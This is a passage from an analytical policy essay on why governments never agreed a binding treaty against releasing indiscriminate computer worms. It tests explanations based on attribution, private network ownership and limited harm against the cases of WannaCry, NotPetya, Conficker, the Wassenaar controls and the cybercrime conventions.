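A delay of seven or eight months would be too long for a government deciding whether to strike back during an attack. It matters less for a treaty, because a court or a group of member states can deal with a breach long after it happened. A slow process also gives the accused state time to answer and makes hasty retaliation against the wrong country less likely.

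Better attribution was evidently not enough to produce a treaty, which suggests that poor attribution was not the main reason for the lack of one. Borghard and Lonergan wrote in January 2018 that attribution had "unquestionably improved", and by the end of February governments had blamed two states for the two most famous worms of 2017. But the United States opposed Russia's resolution that December, and most Western states still insisted on voluntary norms in July 2026.

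This isn't a clean test, because other things changed too, including relations with Russia, which got worse partly because of the attacks that governments could now attribute. The improvement was also uneven. Borghard and Lonergan point out that not all states can trace an attack themselves, or are confident enough in their findings to act on them. A country without good intelligence would have to rely on an American or British accusation, and Russia and North Korea deny the charges.

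Better attribution may also have made a treaty seem less necessary. A government that can identify an attacker can impose sanctions or bring criminal charges without negotiating anything, and the United States did both. A weaker country can't punish Russia by itself, so it would gain more from a rule that obliged others to help. This could help explain why the countries where attribution improved most were the least interested in a treaty.

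Verification did not improve much. Investigators got better at tracing code that had already spread, but tracing reveals little about code that a government has never used. The evidence from after 2018 therefore counts against the claim that poor attribution prevented a ban on release, but it doesn't show that anyone could have checked a ban on possession.

### What captured code can prove

A ban on releasing worms that have no limits on their spread would also require evidence that a particular worm had no such limits. Kaminska and colleagues argue that investigators can usually find this evidence in the code by looking at how the worm first got in, how it moved between machines, and what it did when it arrived.

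Under their test, a worm is indiscriminate if it cannot distinguish its intended target from other systems before it installs its payload. Entry through thousands of networks at once makes this more likely but doesn't prove it. Code that spreads by itself, as Stuxnet did, is not necessarily indiscriminate.

Kaminska and colleagues also say that a worm that damages systems indiscriminately breaks their norm whether the damage was intended or caused by a coding error. This would make a ban much easier to apply than the UN norm against operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, since investigators would not have to prove intent.

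Analysts can establish all of this without secret intelligence and before anyone knows who wrote the worm. Security companies such as Symantec and ESET published detailed studies of Stuxnet and of the operation behind NotPetya, and any laboratory with a sample can check such findings. A government accused of releasing a worm can deny involvement, but it would find it much harder to claim that the code had a target check that nobody can find.

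Some cases would still be difficult. A worm might delete most of its copies before analysts could study them, or carry a target check that every computer in a country would pass. A treaty would also have to say whether a feature like WannaCry's kill switch, whose purpose is unclear, counted as a limit. These drafting problems seem much smaller than the problem of searching another government's networks.

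Kaminska and colleagues' method identifies a breach but not the state behind it. Some advocates of a treaty have suggested creating a joint body to identify the state, modelled on the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force. That system collects seismic and other data, and a centre in Vienna analyses them for members that lack their own experts. A similar body for cyberattacks would help countries without forensic skills, and many governments would find its conclusions more credible than an accusation by the United States.

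Seismic readings can be shared, but some of the evidence about who released a worm may be secret. The American case against North Korea rested partly on classified material, which the United States would be very unlikely to give to a joint body with Russian or Chinese staff. That body might then know less than its best-informed members and be unable to confirm their claims. It could still analyse the code and publish a finding on whether the worm had broken the rule, even if its members went on arguing about who had released it.

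## Did private ownership of networks stand in the way?

One explanation is that a government can make promises only about things it controls, and companies control most of what a worm crosses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, laid out the facts behind this explanation in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). Cyberspace, he said, is "produced, operated, managed and secured by the private sector". The targets of state attacks, from undersea cables to laptops, are civilians' private property, and company engineers respond before any government does.

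The EternalBlue case shows how private ownership limited what a government could promise. Only Microsoft could fix the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and thousands of organisations then had to install the fix. The United States could have warned Microsoft sooner, but it could not have guaranteed to other countries that American networks would be free of the flaw. A treaty that made governments responsible for the security of networks on their territory would have required new powers over companies. Inspectors would also have needed the owners' consent, or a court order, to examine those networks.

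### How much is private?

American officials have said for years that the private sector owns 85% of the country's critical infrastructure. In *Is It Really 85 Percent?*, Rosenzweig (2021), a former Department of Homeland Security official, traced the number to a 2002 government strategy that gave no source and found that later reports had simply repeated it.

*Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (Rosenzweig, 2022) describes a study by three students Rosenzweig had advised, who counted owners in energy, water and food. The private share depended heavily on what they counted. In Florida, private companies made up 77% of utilities, but publicly owned utilities served 92% of the population. The safest statement is probably that of GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which says the private sector owns and operates the majority of critical infrastructure but gives no percentage.

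These figures cover things like American power companies, waterworks and farms. None of them measures the networks that worms cross, which include office computers and the software that runs on them. The figures are also a poor guide to other countries. Rosenzweig writes that the state controls all critical infrastructure in China, and thinks it plausible that the French and German states control more of theirs than the American government does.

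If ownership had been the main obstacle, governments with more control over their networks should have been more willing to accept binding rules. China fits this pattern, since it co-sponsored Russia's codes of conduct, but it had other reasons for its position. Most Western states have joined the United States in insisting on voluntary norms, whatever their mix of public and private ownership.

### The export rule that security researchers stopped

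Companies and researchers once forced governments to rewrite an international rule on hacking tools. The rule came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods whose export each member should control. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or make the machine run instructions from outside.

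According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, the new controls covered the systems and programs that generate intrusion software, deliver it or communicate with it, along with the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, so a finished worm was outside the controls, although much of what its author might use to build it was inside.

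The list had no legal force in the United States until the Commerce Department wrote its own rule. The department's proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, May 2015), would have required a licence to export these items anywhere except Canada. It covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and unpublished research on software flaws and how to exploit them. The department would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits.

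Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program and writes code to prove the flaw exists. Under the proposal, she might have needed a licence before emailing the company the details. The flaw would have remained unfixed while she waited, and anyone else who knew about it could have kept using it.

The department received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (2021), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule, says many commenters complained that it covered far more than intended, put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and could cripple security research. Symantec, whose researchers had analysed Stuxnet, said it would "severely damage legitimate vulnerability research and security testing worldwide". On 30 July 2015, ten days after the comment period closed, The Washington Times (2015) quoted an official as saying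 that there would be a second version and that people could infer the withdrawal of the first.

The United States then went back to the other members. After talks in 2016 and 2017, the group published three main changes in December 2017:

- The controls on hardware and software now refer to "command and control", to single out tools that people can use maliciously.
- The control on technology for developing intrusion software no longer covers what people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack.
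- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

The US Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. It allows exports to most destinations without a licence, but places restrictions on sales to government buyers in listed countries. The exemption also doesn't apply if the exporter knows that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

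This is good evidence that private companies can delay and reshape a rule on tools, but weaker evidence that private ownership of networks stood in the way. The researchers objected because they use the same techniques as attackers, and a security firm that owned no network would have had the same complaint. A narrower version of the rule also survived their objections.

The 2015 proposal would also have restricted what American companies could sell abroad without limiting the US government's own supply of the same tools or what its agencies could do with them. It kept an exception for exports to the US government or on its behalf, and promised favourable treatment to government buyers in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The United States was prepared to impose these restrictions on its companies, at least until they protested.

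### A software company asks for a treaty

In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments to adopt a binding "Digital Geneva Convention" that would protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime, as the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them in war. WannaCry and NotPetya, which both exploited Microsoft's software, spread in May and June of that year.

Microsoft's policy paper *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* listed commitments for governments, several of which would have applied to worms. States would restrain their development of cyber weapons, ensure that any they developed were "limited, precise, and not reusable", and keep them secure. They would also avoid operations that did mass damage to civilian infrastructure. NotPetya would have broken nearly all of these commitments. Stuxnet was precise about what it sabotaged, but it would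 probably have failed the "not reusable" requirement, a very demanding standard for any code that a victim can study.

The paper also called for a strong presumption that governments would report software flaws to the companies concerned. This would have threatened intelligence agencies' secret exploits, which they valued far more than worms. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the idea, since undisclosed flaws in its products harm its customers and its reputation.

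Governments were mostly unenthusiastic about the proposal. Ermert (2017), in *A Digital Geneva Convention*, reported on a discussion of it at a UN-backed internet conference in Geneva in December 2017. Tobias Feakin, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, preferred to have states implement the norms they had already agreed to. He warned that treaty talks could last a decade, while technology moved on and attackers exploited the uncertainty. Ben Hiller, of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, thought a treaty desirable in the long run but doubted that governments would discuss one in the climate of the time. Bangladesh's information minister, Hasanul Haq Inu, was more positive and said Microsoft's initiative "can be a start".

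Neither of the sceptical officials argued that private ownership of the networks prevented governments from making such promises. Andrew Sullivan, an engineer and former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards, came closest to that argument. He said the problems were in the technical design and that people should fix them there. This is a reason to expect little from a treaty, but it would be just as useful for governments to stop attacking the protocols even if the protocols were better.

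*Private-Sector Initiatives for Cyber Norms* (Hinck, 2018) reports that no state had officially endorsed Smith's proposals by June 2018. Microsoft found more support in its own industry. In April 2018, 34 technology companies, including Facebook, signed an accord promising not to help governments attack civilians and businesses. Google, Amazon and Apple had not signed at that point, so Microsoft didn't speak for every large network owner. But a company could stay out of an industry pledge without opposing a treaty on governments, and Hinck describes no company that opposed one.

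Microsoft's proposal shows that one of the most important private owners wanted governments to restrain themselves, and that the governments were the reluctant side. But it was easy for Microsoft to ask for limits on somebody else, so the proposal doesn't show that companies would have welcomed inspectors or new legal duties of their own.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Microsoft's paper cited as a model, is the best counterexample to the claim that governments can't open private property to inspection. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but private companies own many of the factories that could make the ingredients, and use them to produce ordinary goods. Member states therefore declare these plants every year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of them to check the declarations.

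Most members with a chemical industry seem to have managed this. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had received declarations of relevant facilities or activities for 2023 from 88 states, although 20 of those were late (OPCW 2025). India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counts 393 inspections there up to November 2024. In Britain the treaty took effect in April 1997 after "intensive consultations with the UK chemical industry", according to guidance from DESNZ, the government's energy department. Those who drafted the intrusion-software controls could also have consulted the owners early.

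A 1998 American law allows the government to require declarations from private companies and make them admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explains. The government must first ask for the owner's consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a judge must "promptly issue a warrant" once the government has shown a few facts, such as that the convention is in force, according to the U.S. Code's *Warrants* section.

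The legal requirement is stricter for a challenge inspection, which one member can request when it suspects another of cheating. If the owner won't agree, the text on GovInfo, the US government's site for official documents, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. So owners kept some protection from searches, and the United States could still join the treaty.

Computer networks would be much harder to inspect than chemical plants, mainly because code is easy to hide or delete. That would be equally true if the state owned every computer in the country. Under a ban on possessing worms, the most important places to inspect would be intelligence agencies, military units and their contractors, not the companies whose networks a worm might cross.

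### Which rules need the owners?

Private ownership is an obstacle to rules that companies would have to carry out. Governments cannot secure networks, repair software or control the trade in hacking tools without the people who do that work. The Wassenaar episode shows the problem with regulating this work without understanding it.

A rule against governments releasing worms would not require network owners to do anything. A hospital wouldn't have to install anything, and a researcher in Texas could still write an exploit, test it and email it to Germany. The rule would cover only what a government and the people working for it do, which the government can control, though it might choose to break the rule.

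A treaty would have to cover people acting on a state's instructions, because a government might pay a private group to build its worm, as American prosecutors say China did with PlugX. The law on state responsibility already treats such conduct as the state's own. If the treaty also obliged governments to stop private citizens from releasing worms, they would have to police people they don't employ, but most countries already prosecute people who release worms.

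Private ownership could even make a ban on release easier to enforce, because companies often see an outbreak first and hold much of the evidence. Smith said in his 2017 speech that Microsoft's data centres were connected to more than a billion devices. Since the previous summer, the company had used court orders to take down 60 internet domains in 49 countries in response to state attacks. Smith wanted an independent body, with experts from governments, companies and universities, to publish evidence of who was responsible for an attack.

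Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, examined the broader claim that cyberspace is too unusual for the ordinary ways of making rules, partly because companies and engineers help govern it. They concluded that such claims were often wrong or exaggerated. They were writing about norms in general rather than treaties, but a ban on releasing worms would be among the easier cases because only states would have to change their behaviour.

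### Companies and the UN talks in 2026

The ownership explanation assumes that companies are separate from governments, but Russia and China argued at the July 2026 session of the Global Mechanism that the largest ones no longer are. Under the heading "militarisation of the private sector", the Russian delegate said that big technology developers present themselves as neutral multinationals while working as contractors for armies and intelligence services, Kommersant reports. He said this undermined trust in their products and created serious risks to international stability. The Chinese delegate complained that one country, clearly the United States, was using large technology companies directly in military cyber operations.

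Both governments have an interest in discrediting American companies. But if the complaint is partly right, a treaty's drafters have another reason to cover contractors, and an accused state can more easily dismiss a company's evidence about an attack. In 2017 Smith promised that Microsoft would do "100 percent defense and zero percent offense", partly to avoid that problem.

Governments also disagreed about who could attend. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part. Russia alone objected to 43, including security companies, universities and think tanks. One state can block an organisation without giving a reason, and the organisation has no formal appeal. Hakmeh and Kaspar work for two of the blocked organisations, so they are not neutral, but Kommersant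 confirms that Russia rejected applicants. It adds that Russia considered the applicants' earlier statements politicised, and that European countries also turned down some Russian organisations.

Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the talks will lose the knowledge of people who run and defend networks, and that poorer countries will suffer most because they can't afford their own experts. Blocked organisations can still send written comments and may speak in the informal working groups, but they will have less influence on the text. This is a serious loss for rules on network security but matters less for a ban on releasing worms, although engineers could help to define an adequate target check. Russia, the main sponsor of binding rules, was evidently prepared to negotiate them without many of the companies and experts whose cooperation is essential according to the ownership explanation.

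## Was the harm too small, or contained too fast, to force a treaty?

A government that values its offensive cyber tools or distrusts its rivals may still accept a treaty if enough people demand one. Worms may have created too little demand, either because they did too little harm or because technical teams stopped them before public anger could build. These explanations overlap, since an outbreak that ends early does less damage.

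### What the damage estimates are worth

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, by then a former adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House did not publish its calculation. American prosecutors later put the combined losses of three victims (the Heritage Valley hospitals, a FedEx subsidiary and a drug company) at nearly $1 billion. A total of several billion is therefore believable, but $10 billion could be much too high or much too low.

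The figures for WannaCry are weaker. *Cyber Collateral*, by Wheeler and Alderdice, puts its cost at "up to USD 4 billion", with no lower bound. Even the estimates for England's National Health Service (NHS), one of the most closely studied victims, differ more than fifteenfold.

The higher figure is £92 million, which the British health department published in 2018. About £19 million of this was for lost output during the attack, and most of the rest was for restoring computers and data afterwards. National Health Executive's *WannaCry cyber attack cost NHS £92m after 19,000 appointments were cancelled* calls the total a rough estimate, because nobody had collected data on recovery costs.

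The lower estimate, £5.9 million, comes from Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. They point out that the department had assumed WannaCry would disrupt 1% of all services. They instead used hospital records to value the work that infected hospitals failed to do that week. Their figure leaves out family doctors and computer repairs, so the two totals don't measure quite the same thing, but the department's figure for lost output alone is still three times theirs. If estimates vary this much for one health service with good records, a worldwide total is little more than a guess.

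### Cancelled appointments and deaths

*Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

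NHS England, which runs the service nationally, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the true number at more than 19,000, based on the usual number of follow-ups to a first appointment. Ghafur and colleagues found about 13,500 extra cancellations at infected hospitals. At least 139 of the patients affected had urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five hospitals turned away some emergency patients, but nobody recorded how many.

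Ghafur and colleagues looked for extra deaths by comparing the week of the attack with the rest of April to June 2017, and infected hospitals with uninfected ones. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. Across England, 310 people died in accident and emergency departments that week, about 11 fewer than expected, with a margin of error from 48 fewer to 27 more. A large rise in these deaths is therefore very unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a dozen extra deaths. The researchers call mortality "a crude measure of patient harm", and their count left out patients who died on a ward, or months later because their treatment had started late.

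In December 2025 Interface knew of no public, direct link between a state-backed operation and an injury or death, even counting unintended and indirect deaths, such as those from medical complications after a long power cut. But a link becomes public only if someone establishes and publishes it, and it is difficult to establish when the patient was already ill. Interface also lists malware that switched off industrial safety controls, so the lack of known deaths may be partly luck.

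Criminal ransomware shows how such deaths can happen. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which handles blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one contributing factor. In the United States, the health researchers McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, from 2016 to 2021. Because the estimate is statistical, the individual patients cannot be identified.

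WannaCry locked hospitals out of their systems in much the same way. It may have contributed to a few unnoticed deaths, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### How volunteers held off Conficker

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. By late December it had infected at least a million computers. Defenders could have shut down a fixed web address used to send these computers instructions, so each one calculated a new list of 250 addresses every day and tried them all. Conficker's author could run the same calculation, register any of the addresses, and leave instructions there.

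Anyone else who worked out the calculation could register the addresses first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 participants, describes how a group of volunteers did this:

1. In January 2009 a few researchers were buying the addresses themselves, some of them one at a time. A security firm had recently tried the same method against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It ran short of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.
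2. On 3 February, researchers, Microsoft and the FBI met in Atlanta with the companies that manage endings such as .com and .biz. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, also took part and agreed to waive its fees. China's registry joined soon afterwards. By 12 February the group had registered every address that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.
3. Within weeks the author released a new version. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another.
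4. The group had less than three weeks to win over the managers of all those endings. Most agreed to help, but some said they needed a court order. Meanwhile the group missed at least two of the old version's addresses by mistake, and more computers received the new version. Nearly a million did so in all.
5. On 1 April the group blocked the new addresses and nothing happened. A week later the author used the direct links between computers to install fake antivirus software, which removed itself in May. No further version had appeared when the study was written.

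Missing an address mattered more with the older versions, because their copies tried all 250 and an update at a single missed address could reach every infected computer online that day. Copies of the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so an update at one missed address would have reached about 1% of them directly, although those could then have passed it on.

The group largely stopped the author from giving orders to the older versions. But more than five million computers were still infected a year later, and one participant called the effort to clean up infected machines an "absolute failure". Nobody has publicly identified the author.

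It isn't certain that the group prevented a disaster either. The Rendon Group notes that Conficker's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and may have been scared off by the attention. Piscitello (2010), one of ICANN's own security specialists, calls the containment temporary in *Conficker Summary and Review*. He says blocking addresses does not scale, because the worm's author could keep adding more and spreading them over more registries.

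Governments had little to do with this. American public money paid for some of the analysis of the code, but one participant described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

### The address that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry reached the NHS on the morning of 12 May 2017. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and started its emergency plan at 6.45 pm. That evening a security researcher brought the outbreak under control.

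Nobody had registered the web address that WannaCry's kill switch depended on. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who was studying the code, registered it so that he could track the infections. He learned only afterwards that this had stopped WannaCry from locking any more computers.

Hutchins could not help the computers that WannaCry had already locked. But the National Audit Office reports that investigators later found another 21 trusts whose systems had contacted the address without being locked. Some of these trusts may only have been running security checks, while others had probably caught the worm after it became harmless. Of the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, regions that NHS England thinks the worm reached earlier in the day.

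Ghafur and colleagues estimate that if WannaCry had hit every NHS trust as hard as the infected ones, the lost work would have been worth £35 million instead of £5.9 million. Even this could be too low, because patients turned away from one hospital could go to another that was still working. The researchers say nobody knows what would have happened if the neighbouring hospitals had been locked out as well.

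The timing also helped, because most family doctors close at the weekend and staff worked through it to prevent a second wave on Monday. All of this supports the view that fast containment kept the harm down. But the containment was mostly luck, since it depended on a feature WannaCry's creators had put in.

### Why a contained outbreak creates little demand for law

Negotiating a treaty takes years, while a worm may be in the news for a week. If technicians stop it early, there is less harm to be angry about, and the people who warned of a disaster seem to have exaggerated. Officials then tend to ask how to improve the technical response.

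Before 1 April, the people fighting Conficker worried that the press was predicting a catastrophe and that a quiet day would damage their efforts. The day was quiet, and media attention faded.

People drew practical lessons from Conficker. ICANN created a procedure for registries to request quick exemptions from their contracts in an emergency, and proposed a centre to coordinate responses. The Rendon Group recommended, among other things, a small paid staff and an official channel for warning the US government. It also mentioned legislative reform, but did not suggest rules on what governments may do with worms. In May 2009 President Obama used the "disorganized response to Conficker" to argue for reorganising the federal government's own cybersecurity work.

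Piscitello warned against concluding that "formal structures must replace voluntary ones". He thought some registries would refuse to take part in certain responses under any structure, and that relying entirely on formal arrangements would exclude useful people. He was writing about emergency teams, not treaties, but the people who had done most to contain Conficker evidently saw no urgent need for governments to take over.

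Conficker is an imperfect test because most researchers thought an individual or a criminal group wrote it, and a treaty binding governments would have been an odd response to that. WannaCry is a better test because several governments blamed a state for it.

Here too, the official lessons in Britain were mostly about maintenance. The auditors reported that the NHS's own technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the repair, and that every infected organisation could have protected itself with relatively simple steps. The health department put more than £60 million into local systems in 2017–18, agreed a further £150 million over three years, and set up a new security operations centre. Nobody would expect auditors or a health department to propose arms control, but their reports would have left readers thinking that updating Windows was the answer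 to worms.

American policy had encouraged this way of thinking for years. *Virtually Defenseless* (Prieto, 2021) traces it to a 1998 presidential order that left network protection mainly to the market, with government intervention as a last resort. Prieto, who once worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House, says later administrations kept assuming that private spending on defences would be enough. Officials who believed this would have had little reason to want a treaty, and each successful containment would have seemed to confirm their view.

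People clearly drew technical lessons from these outbreaks, but it is much less clear that they would have drawn legal lessons if the technical response had failed.

### NotPetya, which nobody contained

The technical response to NotPetya failed. The worm did most of its damage before defenders understood what it was, and no researcher found an address that would switch it off everywhere. If states had no treaty mainly because outbreaks were contained quickly, NotPetya should have produced a much stronger demand for one.

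Governments did react. The United States announced sanctions a month after blaming Russia, and its prosecutors later charged Russian officers. These measures punished particular people and organisations under national law but created no new international rule.

Governments also had a treaty proposal to consider, Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention, but NotPetya did not lead any state to endorse it officially in the following year.

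NotPetya is only one case, so it can't settle the question. It was also unusual, because Western governments would have had to negotiate the new rule with Russia, which they were accusing of the attack and which had its own treaty to promote. An equally destructive worm from a weaker country might have led to more than NotPetya did. But quick containment can't explain the lack of a treaty after NotPetya, because the worm wasn't contained quickly.

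Conficker's opponents never got rid of it, and millions of computers stayed infected, yet there was no noticeable pressure for new international law. This case also suggests that terrible, visible harm mattered more than the speed of containment.

### Would deaths have made a difference?

A defender of the low-harm explanation can argue that NotPetya caused only financial losses, which governments don't respond to as they do to deaths. Even $10 billion was only about one part in 8,000 of world output in 2017. The losses also fell mainly on companies, many of which could absorb them or claim on insurance.

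Prieto describes two decades of warnings by American politicians about an "electronic Pearl Harbor" or a "cyber 9/11", which led the public to expect physical destruction and many deaths. The attacks that came were less severe, and officials mostly treated each one as a separate incident, so their combined harm never prompted a decision. In October 2021 Chris Inglis, the US national cyber director, said that "a cyber Pearl Harbor is already behind us" and that it had happened cumulatively.

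This is probably right about public opinion, but financial harm has influenced governments more often than the argument suggests. According to Prieto, in 2003 President Bush turned down a plan to cripple Saddam Hussein's finances by cyberattack because officials worried that the effects would spread and cause financial havoc around the world. The promises that the United States and China made in 2015 about trade secrets concerned commercial losses. Governments have also signed treaties against private individuals who write worms, even though the harm from those worms has been mostly financial.

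So the prospect of losing money has been enough to make governments show restraint, make political promises, and agree to binding law on private criminals, but not to accept binding law on their own worms. The size of the harm doesn't explain that difference, because a state's worm can do as much financial damage as a criminal's. Governments' reluctance to restrict themselves explains it better.

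Russia's conduct also counts against the low-harm explanation. It began asking for binding limits in 1998, when worms had done little damage and killed nobody. A state could evidently propose a treaty without casualties, but it might have taken casualties to make the United States and its allies reconsider their refusal, since voters and smaller countries had little reason to press them while the damage was bearable.

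Nobody can say whether deaths would have forced a treaty, because no worm has visibly killed people in large numbers. Deaths from a worm would probably be scattered among hospital patients who were already ill, as the deaths linked to criminal ransomware have been, rather than concentrated in one event like Pearl Harbor. A London hospital trust took a year to confirm one of the ransomware deaths. A worm could therefore contribute to dozens of deaths without shocking the public, if the main evidence were a disputed estimate in a medical journal.

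## What do other treaties show about the rival explanations?

The case of worms alone can't show which explanation is right, because the outcome has always been the same. Other treaties allow a comparison, because the major powers joined some and stayed out of others. They include treaties about malicious code, a treaty under which nobody could verify compliance, and treaties about weapons that killed or maimed thousands of civilians a year.

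### Two treaties against private authors of malicious code

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) mentions the worldwide spread of computer viruses as one reason for it. Members must make certain acts crimes in their own law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) prints the articles, of which four cover worms:

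- Article 2 concerns intentional access to a computer system "without right".
- Article 4 concerns "the damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression of computer data without right".
- Article 5 concerns "serious hindering" of a computer's functioning, for instance by transmitting data. A worm without a payload could break this rule by clogging a network.
- Article 6 concerns producing, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" these offences, if the person means it for that use.

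Article 6 bans building and possessing worms, the kind of ban governments would find hardest to verify in one another. Members may opt out of most of the article.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime repeats these four articles almost word for word as Articles 7, 9, 10 and 11. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

The Budapest convention exempts government agencies through the words "without right". According to its explanatory report, the convention "leaves unaffected conduct undertaken pursuant to lawful government authority", such as acts to protect national security. Each government decides how to put this exemption into its own law. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but any other reading of the convention would be hard to reconcile with ordinary police hacking.

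So if American law lets an NSA programmer write a worm, the United States has no duty to prosecute her. A country that the worm damaged could charge her under its own law, as the United States charged Russian officers over NotPetya, but her government would still not have broken the treaty.

The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest convention as of 2 June 2026, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Israel. Russia and China have not joined. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, says China consistently backed Russian attempts to start a new treaty at the UN instead.

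The UN convention had 95 signatories but only three ratifications in early November 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN office on drugs and crime. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam in *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, China, North Korea, Britain and France have signed. The United States didn't sign in Hanoi and told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty". The Dutch database still didn't list it in October 2026.

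Every state that investigators have linked to one of the worms described earlier has joined the Budapest convention or signed the UN one. Russia, China and North Korea made a weaker commitment, since they had signed the UN convention but not ratified it.

These treaties dealt with the same code, crossing the same private networks. Tracing the people responsible was often impossible, as with Conficker, and worms had not visibly killed anyone. The Budapest convention even requires governments to adopt powers to make companies preserve data and hand it over when an investigator obtains an order. States accepted binding law despite these supposed obstacles, on terms that did not restrict their own agencies.

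### Is criminal law simply easier to agree?

A sceptic could reply that a treaty about criminals is a different sort of bargain, because each government polices people on its own territory and doesn't have to disarm. A member that fails to catch a hacker gains no military advantage, but a state that secretly kept its worms after its rivals had given theirs up might gain one.

Most governments want laws against hacking even without a treaty. The Council of Europe found that by December 2025 about 134 states, or 69% of UN members, had most of the relevant offences in their law. Some probably passed these laws because of the Budapest Convention, so the figure overstates how much agreement existed before it.

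States also got something in return. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that the ability to collect and share electronic evidence drove the UN negotiations and was the main objective of many countries. A ban on releasing worms would offer police forces no comparable benefit.

Both cybercrime conventions were hard to negotiate. The Budapest drafters started in April 1997, needed ten full meetings and fifteen drafting meetings, and missed their first deadline, the end of 1999, by a year. The UN convention took five years, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024). Near the end, Iran forced votes on removing human rights safeguards and lost every vote. Governments were willing to put in this effort for a treaty on other people's malicious code.

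Criminal-law treaties can also cover governments. The 1984 Convention against Torture requires states to punish torture specifically when public officials take part or acquiesce in it. Leaving state agencies out of the cybercrime treaties was therefore a choice, though a common one. The 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings excludes the activities of armed forces, so the Budapest drafters followed a familiar pattern and need not have had worms in mind.

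The comparison is strong evidence that private networks and low casualties do not prevent binding law. It is weaker evidence on attribution, because failing to identify a culprit matters less in a criminal treaty. It also fits only one version of the self-interest explanation, that states wanted to keep using offensive tools. It provides little evidence about secrecy or the fear that rivals would cheat.

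Both negotiations also bear on the Western objection about content. Some Budapest delegations wanted to outlaw racist propaganda online, but others objected on free-speech grounds, so the committee left the ban out and proposed a separate protocol. At the UN, Russia wanted a treaty against "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities" but got one that covers hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*. Russia planned to ratify it with reservations. If Western governments assumed that any UN treaty Russia sponsored would become a treaty on censorship, they were evidently too pessimistic.

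They had reason to worry, because Russia has tried again. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that would add offences involving extremism, public disorder and historical content. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want evidence of a real gap before adding anything. Even a narrow treaty on worms might have faced the same pressure to expand after its adoption.

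### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

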